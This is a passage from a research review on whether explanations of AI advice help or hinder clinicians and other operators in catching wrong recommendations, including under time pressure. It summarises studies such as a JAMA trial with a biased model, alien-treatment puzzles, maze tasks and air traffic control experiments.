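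People also commonly mistake what influenced the model for a cause in the world. Tešić and Hahn (2022) ran two experiments, with 364 people in total, on counterfactual explanations of an AI system's predictions. People who saw these explanations were more likely to believe that the features caused the outcome in real life. Telling them that such systems capture correlations, which need not be causal, weakened the effect. The experiments did not test feature scores, but people probably misread a red bar labelled "high lactate" in the same way.

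Clinicians also draw conclusions about the patient from explanations of the model. Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, showed 39 nurses and physicians five patients whom a deep network had rated at high risk of deterioration. The clinicians first ranked the five features they thought best indicated the patient's risk. They then saw three explanations in random order and could revise the ranking after each. The explanations were feature scores from Integrated Gradients, a counterfactual explanation, and a rule listing conditions that were enough for the high rating.

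| Average response | Feature scores | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Increased my trust" (−2 to +2) | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| "Increased my understanding of the model" (−2 to +2) | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| "I understood the explanation" (−2 to +2) | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Features moved in the ranking | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

The clinicians changed their minds about which information about the patient mattered after learning what the model had weighted heavily. This is reasonable if the model detected something they missed. But if the model relies on a shortcut, such as the hour when staff ordered a test, the clinicians can come to rely on it too.

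Feature scores did best on every row, and Brown and colleagues recommend that developers give them priority. Thirty of the 39 clinicians wanted only the top few features, and 18 wanted to see several types of explanation together. These preferences can help a designer choose a layout, but they are weak evidence that feature scores are safer. The clinicians rated their own understanding and never had to predict the model's output. All five patients were meant to look seriously ill, so higher trust was never a mistake. In the final questionnaire, the differences in trust and understanding between the three explanation types were no longer statistically significant.

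In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025), ten Italian clinicians each judged ten COVID-19 patients whom a model had assigned to hospital or home care. They saw each prediction with three explanations and preferred SHAP, mainly because it was simple. Half the predictions were wrong, but the clinicians agreed with 86 per cent on average. Even if they accepted every correct prediction, they must also have accepted at least 72 per cent of the wrong ones.

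That figure overstates the danger somewhat. "Wrong" meant the prediction differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic, which may not always have been best for the patient. Participants also saw the five correct predictions before the five wrong ones, which could have built up their trust. Because nobody judged predictions without explanations, the study can't show whether the explanations increased agreement.

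Familiar-looking factors may raise confidence more reliably than they improve accuracy. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) began with a Shapley-based explanation of a network that recommends insulin doses. Specialists objected to some of the scores, so the researchers changed the calculation to penalise scores that conflicted with medical knowledge. The ten highest-ranked items then included 80.6 per cent of the factors that specialists considered most important, up from 58.6 per cent.

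The penalty made the explanations more plausible but possibly less faithful to the network. In one example, the original explanation gave a negative score to a reduced insulin dose combined with rising blood glucose, and the penalty made that score positive. If the network really had lowered its recommendation because of that combination, the corrected explanation would have hidden a fault from the doctor.

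Eight clinicians then chose doses for 40 patient records. The researchers measured their error as the average distance from the doses that an expert panel recommended:

| Help given | Average error (units of insulin) | Confidence (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| Recommended dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| Recommended dose and explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

Clinicians were significantly more accurate with the dose and explanation together than with no help, mainly among the less experienced. But adding the explanation did not significantly improve accuracy over the dose alone, which is the comparison that tests the explanation. Every clinician also went through the conditions in the same order, seeing the same cases each time at least a week apart, so practice may account for part of the improvement.

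### Whether clinicians notice wrong advice

The best evidence on wrong AI advice comes from *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), a randomised study published in *JAMA*. In it, 457 American hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the advice they received came from a standard model and some from a systematically biased one, which might, for example, diagnose pneumonia in any patient aged 80 or over. About half also saw heat maps on the chest X-rays.

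Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time. The table gives the change in percentage points:

| Source of advice | Prediction alone | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The harm from the biased model was about four times the benefit from the standard model. At that ratio, the harm would cancel the benefit if one prediction in five were biased.

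In this study, heat maps recovered only 2.3 points of the loss, although developers often present them as a safeguard against this kind of failure. The difference was not statistically significant, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. A moderate benefit is still possible, but heat maps of this kind are unlikely to undo most of the harm from a biased model.

Heat maps added little to the help neurosurgeons got from a fairly good model. In *Evaluating the clinical utility of artificial intelligence assistance and its explanation on the glioma grading task* (2024), Jin, Fatehi and colleagues asked 35 neurosurgeons to grade brain tumours from 25 MRI scans each. The surgeons were right 82.5 per cent of the time alone, 87.7 per cent with the model's predictions and 88.5 per cent with heat maps added. The extra gain from the heat maps was not statistically significant. The model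 was 88.0 per cent accurate, and the surgeons improved largely by adopting its answers when they disagreed with it. According to the researchers, the heat maps did not describe clinical features in a way that would help a surgeon recognise a wrong prediction.

Prescribing is harder to score, because doctors often disagree about the best dose. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) therefore measured how much advice influenced the doses doctors chose. They gave 86 intensive-care doctors 16 cases each and asked for doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Depending on the case, a doctor saw no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI recommendation, or an AI recommendation with a simple list of important features.

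The AI recommendation shifted fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 millilitres an hour compared with no advice, and by 85 when the feature list was added. The vasopressor shift was the same with or without the list. Decisions took about 80 seconds either way, so the doctors may not have spent much time on the list. The study can't show whether they would have caught an unsafe dose, but it gives no reason to think that the list changed what they did.

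It also shows why experimenters should record behaviour as well as opinion, because how useful the doctors said they found the explanations did not correlate with how closely they followed the explained recommendations. Some complained that the listed features were medically implausible. The researchers point out that this creates a dilemma for designers, because a model may be valuable precisely when it finds patterns that doctors don't recognise.

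A later experiment, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), examined whether doctors turn to explanations when advice looks dangerous. Nineteen intensive-care physicians treated a mannequin in a simulation suite, with a nurse and working monitors, while wearing glasses that tracked their eyes. They prescribed doses, saw a safe or unsafe AI recommendation alongside four kinds of explanation, and could then change their prescriptions.

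The physicians looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations (brief pauses of the eye) against 704. Fixations on each explanation averaged 94 with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice. This 25 per cent difference was not statistically significant, but the researchers calculated that their sample was too small to detect such a difference reliably, so the physicians may still have paid more attention to explanations when the advice was unsafe. The researchers also found no sign that explanations had protected anyone from bad advice.

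The physicians seemed to recognise some unsafe advice. Their final vasopressor doses differed from the recommendation by much more when it was unsafe (0.30 micrograms per kilogram per minute) than when it was safe (0.04). They had examined the mannequin and chosen their own doses first, so they may have judged the recommendation against their own view of the patient and had little need for the explanations. They rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but the ratings again did not correlate with how much they looked at the explanations.

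In ten further insulin cases, He and colleagues secretly replaced the explanation with a faulty one, made by shuffling the factors and their scores. The benefit of the explained advice shrank and in places reversed, especially for junior doctors. The measure of benefit combined accuracy with confidence, so a doctor who sensibly became less confident after reading a faulty explanation could score lower. Because the faulty explanations accompanied the network's usual doses, the test shows that clinicians respond to an explanation's content, but not that a good explanation would help them reject a wrong dose.

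Nagendran and colleagues cite a non-clinical experiment in which good and poor explanations increased the influence of AI advice by the same amount. Simply being given an explanation may have reassured people.

The wider research on medical imaging shows a similar gap between opinions and decisions. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Feature scores were more often linked to better opinions of the system, but their effect on decisions and on automation bias was less clear. In several studies, explanations that showed similar past cases or named medical concepts did better on both opinions and decisions. The reviewers call the whole body of evidence methodologically fragile, which is a reason to test those alternatives before adopting them.

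### Explanations in words

A written explanation avoids some of the problems of bars and heat maps because everyone can read it, but it could also be more persuasive without being more informative. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues tested this with 320 people online in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026). Each person judged 20 cases, predicting either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a language model's prediction, which was right about 70 per cent of the time. One group saw only the prediction, and three others also saw a written explanation that was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive.

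Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People who saw the neutral explanation followed the model significantly more often than those who saw only the prediction. When the researchers analyzed right and wrong predictions separately, they found that much of the extra reliance was on the wrong ones, as in the invented table above. They hadn't planned this analysis, so it needs repeating. If the result holds, it would explain how reliance could rise without a gain in accuracy.

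The extremely persuasive text did not increase reliance further, and people seem to have found it less convincing. They also took longest to decide after reading it, even though the researchers started timing only when the whole text had appeared. Designers who want to help people judge a model should probably avoid persuasive language altogether.

Better understanding doesn't necessarily change decisions either. Marusich and colleagues describe earlier work by Martens and colleagues, who used a language model to turn SHAP scores into short stories. People understood the model's reasoning much better from the stories than from the raw scores, but this had no effect on whether their decisions agreed with the model's.

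The most favourable recent result comes from radiology. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave each of 101 American radiologists 20 cases, with a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan per case. The radiologists had no upper time limit and typed their own diagnoses. One group worked alone, and the others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a plain answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a step-by-step explanation leading to one diagnosis.

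Radiologists with the step-by-step explanation were more accurate than those working alone (by 12.2 percentage points), those with the list (by 9.7 points) and those with the plain answer (by 7.2 points). The researchers conclude that seeing the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors.

Much of the 7.2-point difference could be due to GPT-4 giving more accurate answers when asked to reason step by step. It was right in 80 per cent of cases, compared with 75 per cent when it gave plain answers. The step-by-step format kept its advantage when the researchers used a statistical model to adjust for whether the advice and explanation were correct. But they found no significant effect when they kept only the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or equally wrong in every format. They note that this second analysis also removes cases in which the format may have mattered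 most.

The figures for wrong advice are more direct evidence about catching errors:

| Advice and explanation both wrong | Radiologists who followed the advice |
|---|---|
| Plain answer | 30.6% |
| Step-by-step explanation | 30.4% |
| List of five diagnoses | 80.0% |

The step-by-step explanation was much safer than the list but no safer than the plain answer, although the plain answers sometimes included a few words of justification and the wrong cases were not identical across formats. It did seem to help persuade radiologists to accept correct advice. With it, 94.0 per cent followed a correct diagnosis even when the explanation contained errors, compared with 81.2 per cent with the plain answer. The step-by-step format therefore seems to have reduced underreliance in this trial without increasing overreliance, which would be a real benefit. The explanations averaged 189 words, which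 would take about 47 seconds to read at the speed assumed earlier.

### When an explanation makes checking cheap

These mixed results have led some researchers to conclude that people are too inclined to trust machines. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues argue instead that people decide, more or less sensibly, whether checking the advice is worth the effort. In their account, an explanation reduces overreliance if checking the advice with it takes less effort than doing the task from scratch.

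In five studies, a total of 731 people had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Finding the way through a large maze is slow, but if the explanation draws the AI's route, a participant can follow the line to see whether it runs into a wall. Explanations reduced overreliance in hard mazes, where they saved a lot of work. Overreliance also depended on how difficult the explanation was to use and how much money was on offer for a correct answer.

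A simple version of the calculation is that checking pays when

*q* × *p* × *L* > *v*

Here *p* is the chance that the advice is wrong, *q* is the chance that checking reveals the error, *L* is the time lost by acting on wrong advice, and *v* is the time the check takes. Suppose the advice is wrong one time in five and each mistake wastes 60 seconds. Someone who never checks loses an average of 0.2 × 60 = 12 seconds per maze.

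| Way of checking | Time needed (*v*) | Chance of finding an error (*q*) | Average saving | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the maze | 30 s | 1 | 12 s | No |
| Follow the drawn route | 5 s | 1 | 12 s | Yes |
| Read an explanation that rarely exposes errors | 5 s | 0.1 | 1.2 s | No |

The last row looks most like a list of feature scores. However quickly a nurse reads the list, she still has to examine the patient to find out whether the alarm is real, as she would have without the list. The difficulty of verifying advice should therefore be measured by the time and effort it takes to reach a justified verdict on it, rather than to read the explanation.

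This accounts for several of the results above. A clinician who sees a heat map over a lung still has to interpret the X-ray to know whether the patient has pneumonia. A stranger who reads a written argument about a student can't use it to confirm that the student will pass. In both cases, the explanation gives people another reason to agree but doesn't make the answer easier to check.

The radiology trial fits this pattern less well. A step-by-step explanation names findings that a radiologist can look for on the scan, yet these explanations didn't help radiologists catch more wrong diagnoses than plain answers did. One possible reason is that radiologists could already check a plain diagnosis against the scan about as easily.

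Participants in the maze studies relied less on wrong advice when they had more money to gain from a correct answer, but higher stakes won't make an explanation useful if it can't reveal the error. Mistakes can do far more harm in medicine, and clinicians are used to taking care, yet the biased model still misled many of them in the *JAMA* study. However, they were judging written cases, so no patient would have suffered.

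Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, tested the account harder, with decisions that effort alone can't settle. They asked 200 people to read short biographies and choose each person's profession from five: teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. Everyone saw a model's prediction, and about half also saw LIME scores as highlights on the words that counted most for and against that prediction. The analysis used 14 biographies that the model got wrong.

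The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they judged a biography without AI. If *a* is the share who chose the most popular answer, then

difficulty = 1 − (*a* − 0.2) / 0.8

If everyone agrees, the difficulty is 0. If people are evenly split among the five professions, *a* is 0.2 and the difficulty is 1. If 60 per cent agree on a biography, its difficulty is 0.5.

The highlights reduced overreliance on the model when the biographies were easy, but this benefit disappeared as the decisions became harder, and on the hardest ones the highlights may even have increased overreliance. Zhang and colleagues had expected no effect on the easy biographies, because people could classify those without help. But if a biography plainly describes a surgeon and the model answers "teacher", with the word "students" highlighted, the reader already knows the answer and can see where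 the model went wrong. If the biography could describe either a physician or a professor, a highlighted "students" looks like a good reason to answer "professor".

Explanations did help with the hard tasks in the maze studies, but those tasks were hard in a different way. A hard maze takes effort to solve, but anyone can recognise a correct route once they see it, so an explanation can save effort. A hard biography takes no longer to read than an easy one, but it remains uncertain however carefully someone reads it, because the reader lacks knowledge that an explanation can't supply.

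Many urgent clinical decisions are closer to the biographies. A nurse hardly needs the alarm when a patient is obviously deteriorating, and she may reject a false one without help when the patient is obviously well. She most needs help with patients who could be either, the kind of case where highlights stopped helping. Experts find more cases easy. This may be why, in the insulin study, faulty explanations did the most harm among junior doctors, who had less knowledge to check them against.

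A hospital can find out which problem it has by adding one condition to the trial. Some nurses use the explanation as they normally would, while others must check every piece of advice and say whether it is right. If the second group still misses the wrong advice, the explanation lacks the information they need, and neither training nor more time with it is likely to help much. If the second group catches the errors but the first doesn't, the explanation contains the information, but checking it takes more effort than nurses will normally spend. The hospital can then use the second group's time to estimate how long checking takes and compare that with the seconds available on the ward.

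## Measuring what time pressure changes

Nurses in an untimed trial can check advice for as long as they like. On the ward, a deadline rules out the slower checks and might also change how nurses treat advice they do have time to check. Most experiments on time pressure measure how a deadline affects people's use of advice, but very few isolate its effect on their use of explanations.

### Why a deadline should matter

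A deadline makes every check more expensive. In the maze example, following the drawn route took 5 seconds and saved 12 on average, so it was worth doing. But a patient may get worse while the nurse checks. If each second of checking costs as much as *c* of the seconds lost to a mistake, checking pays only when

*q* × *p* × *L* > *c* × *v*

With the maze numbers, this is 12 > 5*c*, so the check stops being worthwhile once *c* exceeds 2.4. Someone who follows more wrong advice under a deadline may therefore be making a sensible trade-off.

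People also tend to start from the first figure they see, called an anchor, and adjust it as they take in more evidence. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, treat AI advice as an anchor and expect people in a hurry to stop adjusting too early. Suppose an alarm puts a patient's risk at 80 per cent, but the bedside signs would eventually persuade the nurse that it is 20 per cent. If she closes half the remaining gap every 5 seconds, her estimate is 50 per cent after 5 seconds and 35 per cent after 10. If she calls a doctor for any risk she puts above 40 per cent, she makes an unnecessary call with 5 seconds to decide, but not with 10. These numbers are invented, but Swaroop and colleagues cite work by Rastogi and colleagues in which people given more time were less anchored to the AI's answer.

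People in a hurry also use less of the available information. According to *Research on Interactive Design Method of Radar Display* (2025), they tend to switch from compensatory strategies, in which a reassuring value can offset a worrying one, to faster but poorer strategies that don't weigh the values against each other. A short list of top factors could encourage this. For example, a nurse might read "high lactate" and decide without considering that the patient is sitting up and talking.

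Finally, she can't look at the list and the patient at the same time. If she has 8 seconds and spends 3 on the list, she has 5 left for the patient, and even a faithful list may not be worth those 3 seconds.

### Setting a deadline and counting the errors

An experimenter can't create time pressure just by putting a clock on the screen. *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites research by Ordóñez and colleagues on this point. In a study of 197 people, the measure that best captured the effect of time pressure was the shortfall in time as a share of the time required:

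time pressure = (time required − time available) / time required

A nurse who needs 20 seconds but has only 8 is 12 seconds short, so her time pressure is 12/20, or 0.6. A colleague who needs only 6 seconds is under no time pressure with the same deadline. The experimenter therefore has to measure how long people take without a deadline before setting one, and should expect the same deadline to put more pressure on novices than on experts.

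The experimenter also has to decide what happens when time runs out. With a soft deadline, the clock turns red but people can still answer. With a hard one, the screen moves on, and the unanswered cases can distort the results. Suppose nurses with no deadline see 100 pieces of wrong advice, follow 40 and reject 60. With a hard deadline, they follow 40, reject 30 and run out of time on the other 30. An experimenter who drops the unanswered cases will report that overreliance rose from 40 per cent to 57 per cent (40/70). In fact, the nurses followed as much wrong advice as before, and the harm from the deadline was that 30 patients were left without a decision.

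Experimenters should therefore report unanswered cases separately from overreliance and underreliance. They should also record whether people opened the patient's record or otherwise checked the advice, and whether they missed anything else while reading the explanation. Some recent studies of demanding tasks use similarly broad measures. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human-Autonomy Teaming Task* (Boyer, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) assesses workload and situational awareness as well as performance and trust. *Efficiency Pitfalls of Explainable AI in Clinical Diagnostic and Treatment Human-AI Workflows* (2026) examines ophthalmologists' efficiency alongside their accuracy.

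### Prescribing for aliens against the clock

Swaroop and colleagues ran the most informative experiments on advice under a deadline. They asked people online to play a doctor treating sick aliens. Each puzzle showed an alien's symptoms, the treatment rules for that alien and five medicines. In one puzzle, the alien was thirsty, vomiting and bloated, with a migraine and brain fog. One rule was that brain fog implied low blood pressure. Another was that migraine, thirst, bloating and low blood pressure together called for tranquilizers. Tranquilizers were therefore the best answer and earned 1 point. Vitamins were acceptable but accounted for fewer symptoms, so they earned half a point. Any other medicine earned nothing.

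The AI recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, an acceptable one 20 per cent and a wrong one 20 per cent, for an average score of 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.70. Each recommendation came with a one-line explanation naming an intermediate symptom, such as low blood pressure. Participants could check this explanation against the rules on the screen, so it was more like a step in a proof than a feature score.

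Some participants worked alone, some saw the advice before deciding, some decided before seeing the advice, and some got a random mixture of these three arrangements. Those under time pressure saw one countdown for the whole shift and another that allowed 60 seconds for each alien. The second countdown turned orange, then red, and then went into negative numbers, but people could still answer. Participants who decided before seeing the advice had another 20 seconds to revise their answer.

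Overreliance was the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that a participant adopted. In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between timed and untimed five-minute shifts. Among people who saw the advice first, overreliance was 0.51 without the timers and 0.56 with them, a difference that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.13). But the comparison was flawed because people kept working quickly after a timed shift, even once the timers had disappeared.

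The second experiment therefore assigned each of 316 people to work with or without timers for a single 20-minute shift. Each cell below gives the untimed result and then the timed one:

| Arrangement | Average score | Seconds per case | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.66 → 0.51 | 86 → 44 | |
| Advice first | 0.77 → 0.74 | 76 → 41 | 0.41 → 0.59 |
| Decision first | 0.79 → 0.76 | 79 → 55 | 0.36 → 0.44 |
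| Mixture | 0.73 → 0.73 | 76 → 54 | 0.50 → 0.44 |

This time, overreliance rose significantly among people who saw the advice first (*p* = 0.008). Without timers, the three groups with advice did not differ significantly on any measure. With timers, the advice-first group was faster than the other two and overrelied more. That group averaged 41 seconds per case, well under the 60 seconds allowed, so the timer seems to have made people hurry more than they needed to.

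Timed participants' average score fell by only 0.03. Wrong and second-best recommendations made up 40 per cent of all recommendations, so a rise of 18 percentage points in overreliance means that people adopted about 7 more of them in every 100 cases. Half of them were second-best medicines worth 0.5, and timed participants scored only 0.51 on their own, so on average they lost almost nothing by accepting a second-best medicine. Mistakes may do more harm on a hospital ward, and the same behaviour would have looked reckless if the scoring had deducted ten points for a wrong medicine.

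The advice also helped more under time pressure. Without timers, people who saw it first scored 0.11 higher than people working alone, and with timers they scored 0.23 higher. Removing the advice would have made the timed group in this experiment much less accurate, which a hospital could miss if it measured only overreliance.

Among timed participants, those who saw the advice first scored about 1.1 points a minute (average score divided by average time), compared with 0.8 for those who decided first and 0.7 for those who worked alone. This favours showing the advice first when a queue of patients is waiting. The difference matters less to a nurse who has one decision to make and gains nothing by finishing before the deadline.

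Every group that received advice also saw an explanation, so the experiments can't show whether the explanations raised or lowered overreliance. Swaroop and colleagues ask whether a recommendation alone would have produced similar results.

### Delaying the advice for people who overrely

A person's tendency to overrely was fairly stable. Swaroop and colleagues split participants into a more reliant and a less reliant half, and people's group in the first ten minutes predicted their group in the last ten. None of the personality traits measured by questionnaire significantly predicted overreliance.

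The researchers then looked at people given the mixture of arrangements under time pressure. On hard puzzles, the half who relied more on the advice scored 55 per cent when they saw it first and 70 per cent when they had to decide first, but deciding first took them longer. The less reliant half were about equally accurate either way, and faster with the advice first. When a case looks hard, a system could therefore hold back its advice from people who overrely and show it to everyone else immediately.

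The analysis was exploratory, and the figures of 55 and 70 per cent probably come from only about two dozen people. A hospital would also struggle to identify who overrelies, because it would need to know which advice was wrong. It could test nurses in training on cases with known answers, but they might not behave the same way on the ward.

Withholding advice some of the time might make people overrely on it when it does appear. Without timers, people who saw advice first only some of the time overrelied on it more in those cases than people who always saw it first, as though its scarcity had made it more valuable. Swaroop and colleagues found no significant effect of this kind under time pressure, perhaps because overreliance was already high.

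### When a deadline lowers reliance

*Offloading Score* (2026) tests a new measure of how much people rely on outside tools by checking whether scores are higher among people given one hour for a programming task than among people given four. The test assumes that time pressure increases reliance, for which the paper cites "robust evidence." But that evidence includes work by Swaroop and colleagues in which only one of two experiments found a significant increase, and other results are mixed.

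Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, studied only people who answered before seeing the AI's advice. They separately varied the time for studying a case and the time for revising the answer after seeing the advice. Shortening the study time had different effects in different tasks. Shortening the revision time usually made people follow the advice less, and in general people tended to keep their original answers.

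Under a deadline, people may stick with whichever answer they already have. That would be the AI's answer if they saw the advice first, and their own if they decided first. This would explain the results of Cao and colleagues and the large rise in Swaroop and colleagues' advice-first group, but it fits less well with the small rise when people decided first (from 0.36 to 0.44). Neither team tested this conjecture directly.

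A nurse with no time to reconsider will reject correct advice as well as incorrect advice, so lower reliance on the model isn't necessarily an improvement. Deciding before seeing the model's advice also doesn't help when the nurse and the model make the same mistake. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2025) studies this kind of false confirmation in pathology and suggests that time pressure may make it worse.

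In one online experiment, people judged whether reviews were spam while researchers varied the pay, the time limit and the kind of explanation. Some combinations of pressure and explanation improved how people used the advice they were given, and others made it worse. The stakes were low, but the result suggests that an explanation that works without a deadline may not work with one.

*Investigating the Temporal Aspects of AI Explanations*, a master's thesis (Greinecker, 2025), tested explanations and time limits in the same experiment. 239 people searched crowded "Where's Waldo?" pictures while an AI suggested whether Waldo was there. Half the decisions had a time limit. Some participants also saw the AI's confidence, mock-up LIME highlights or both. The time limit made people less accurate and less confident, but more inclined to follow the AI. People who saw the highlights answered faster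 and followed the AI more, but were no more accurate.

The highlights increased agreement mainly when the AI correctly reported that Waldo was present and when it wrongly reported that he was absent. The first effect is useful because a person can look at the marked spot and see him. But nobody can confirm that he is absent without searching the whole picture, so the highlights may have led people to stop looking. Greinecker worries that a doctor could accept an AI's report that a patient has no tumour in the same way. With a bedside alarm, a reassuring explanation beside a low risk score could lead staff not to check the patient.

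### Soldiers, air traffic controllers and doctors

The shortest time limits come from studies of military and security tasks. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Rieger and Manzey in which people screened luggage X-rays in 4.5 or 9 seconds. People performed worse under time pressure with or without a decision aid, and they agreed with many of the aid's wrong recommendations. The paper also describes an experiment by Tatasciore and Loft in which people assigning unmanned vehicles to missions had 12 or 25 seconds to accept or reject automated advice. They detected fewer errors in the advice when they had 12 seconds.

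Salatino and colleagues asked 36 Belgian cadets and officers to act as drone operators and decide whether to attack. In some scenarios an attack was plainly justified, in others it was plainly wrong, and in the rest an attack would have endangered civilians or infrastructure while sparing allied troops. Participants had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide. In half the trials, they received a recommendation from an AI after reading the scenario.

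Participants attacked in 96 per cent of the scenarios where an attack was justified, 2 per cent of those where it was wrong and 60 per cent of the morally difficult ones. Only the type of scenario had a reported effect on these rates. The deadline and the AI changed how responsible participants felt, which they rated on a scale from −100 to 100. Their average rating fell from 75.2 without the AI to 69.1 with it, and from 73.3 with a 15-second deadline to 70.8 with a 4-second one.

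Salatino and colleagues take the second fall as support for the idea that time pressure may lead to overreliance. It is only weak support, because they did not measure whether participants followed wrong advice. The attack rates don't show whether participants relied too much on the advice either. In the plain scenarios people made almost no mistakes, so 4 seconds may have been enough time. In the morally difficult ones, the advice could have pushed some people towards attacking and others away from it, leaving the average unchanged. A drop of 2.4 points on a 200-point scale is also small, though it deserves attention when the decision is whether to kill people.

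In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain activity of 11 experienced controllers and 10 students near the end of their training. A program searched for ways to keep aircraft apart and proposed the best one it found. One display showed only the proposed routes, the instructions to give and the smallest distance between the aircraft. The other added a heat map of the routes the program had explored, with green where the aircraft would stay more than 7 nautical miles apart and red where they would not.

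A controller can use this heat map to see what would happen if an aircraft turned left instead of right, and so compare the proposal with the alternatives. The map does not show feature scores. It is much closer than those scores to what the controllers Fennedy and colleagues interviewed said they wanted to know about separation between aircraft.

The researchers estimated mental workload from electrodes on the scalp:

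workload = theta activity at the front of the head / alpha activity towards the back

Theta and alpha are slow rhythms in the brain's electrical activity. Theta tends to rise with mental effort and alpha to fall, so a higher theta-to-alpha ratio indicates more effort. The ratio was significantly lower with the heat map (*p* = 0.034), for both experts and students. But the display accounted for only 1.6 per cent of the variation in the ratio, because the ratio varied far more between people than between displays. Participants were more willing to use the system with the heat map (*p* = 0.048), but did not think it would help their performance more.

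Cartocci and colleagues suggest that such displays could lead to quicker decisions and fewer errors. The study doesn't establish this, because the heat map may have reduced controllers' workload either by making the proposal easier to check or by reassuring them so that they checked it less. To tell which, the experimenters would have had to include some bad proposals and see who rejected them.

The interviews were less favourable to the heat map than the brain recordings were. The experts preferred the plain display. Controllers said the plain display helped them resolve conflicts faster, and worried that the heat map would clutter the screen and narrow their attention. They thought the heat map was more valuable for training and planning, when time is less critical, and wanted to be able to call it up when needed. The experiment did not vary the time available, so these are informed opinions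 about the effect of time pressure rather than measurements of it. Cartocci and colleagues expect tower controllers, who have less time than those handling aircraft en route, to need something much simpler, such as a colour-coded alert.

Doctors raise similar objections to being made to think before they see the AI's advice. In *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023), ophthalmologists considered ways of reducing the anchoring effect of AI support when they screen images of the retina. Several expected that deciding first would improve diagnoses but reduce efficiency, since they would have to examine each image themselves instead of getting a quick overview from the AI's colour labels. One said that with unlimited time "this would be the optimal way to do it". Few time-critical settings allow the extra time. In the timed alien puzzles, deciding first took an extra 14 seconds per case,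 which would use up the time most nurses have.

Not every explanation slows professionals down. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), radiologists worked no more slowly with explanations and were 4.7 percentage points more accurate, although they overruled only 50.8 per cent of wrong predictions, compared with 57.7 per cent without explanations. In a spacecraft-fault exercise, *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* found the most advanced explanations particularly helpful when the diagnosis was uncertain. But more detailed explanations usually take longer to read, so an operator with a deadline may not have time for them in the uncertain cases where they help most.

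### From online participants to trained crews

A paid participant who treats aliens for 20 minutes differs from a nurse or controller in ways that could change the results in either direction. Trained crews know their task and can often recognise bad advice without working through it. They also have colleagues to ask, and their mistakes can kill people. But they may have seen the same system be right hundreds of times, which could make them less watchful than someone using it for the first time.

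Swaroop and colleagues acknowledge that their puzzles put all the relevant information on the screen and required no prior knowledge. They cite earlier work suggesting that experts may behave much like online participants, but say that nobody knows whether this holds under time pressure.

Some untimed comparisons suggest caution about explanations. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Stanford and Columbia on diagnosing skin conditions with several kinds of explanation. The resulting paper's title refers to "divergent impacts" on clinicians and lay people, so findings from one group may not carry over to the other. Training also doesn't guarantee that people will use explanations well. In *The explainable AI dilemma under knowledge imbalance in specialist AI for glaucoma*,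 Gomez, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 87 optometrists AI advice on glaucoma referrals, and the optometrists' accuracy rose from 51 to 60 per cent. Adding explanations did not raise accuracy further, and post-hoc ones made the optometrists follow wrong advice more often. The AI alone was 80 per cent accurate, so the optometrists were often unable to tell when it was right.

Practice under pressure may matter as much as expertise. In Swaroop and colleagues' first experiment, people who had worked through one timed shift kept their faster habits afterwards, and adding the timers then made little difference to their overreliance. Emergency staff, who have worked under time pressure for years, may resemble those participants more than the newcomers in the second experiment. If so, a deadline in a test would change their behaviour less. A small change would not prove that they are safe, because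 they may bring hurried habits to the untimed half of the test as well.

Trained crews who see advice first may follow more of it under a deadline, as newcomers to the alien puzzles did, but the 18-point rise in that experiment is a poor guide to the size of any change among crews. None of these experiments shows whether feature scores help or harm a trained operator who has seconds to act.

To find out, researchers would need to give trained operators right and wrong advice, with and without feature scores, and with and without a realistic deadline. These invented overreliance rates show what they would be looking for:

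| | Advice alone | Advice with feature scores |
|---|---|---|
| No deadline | 40% | 30% |
| Deadline | 60% | 60% |

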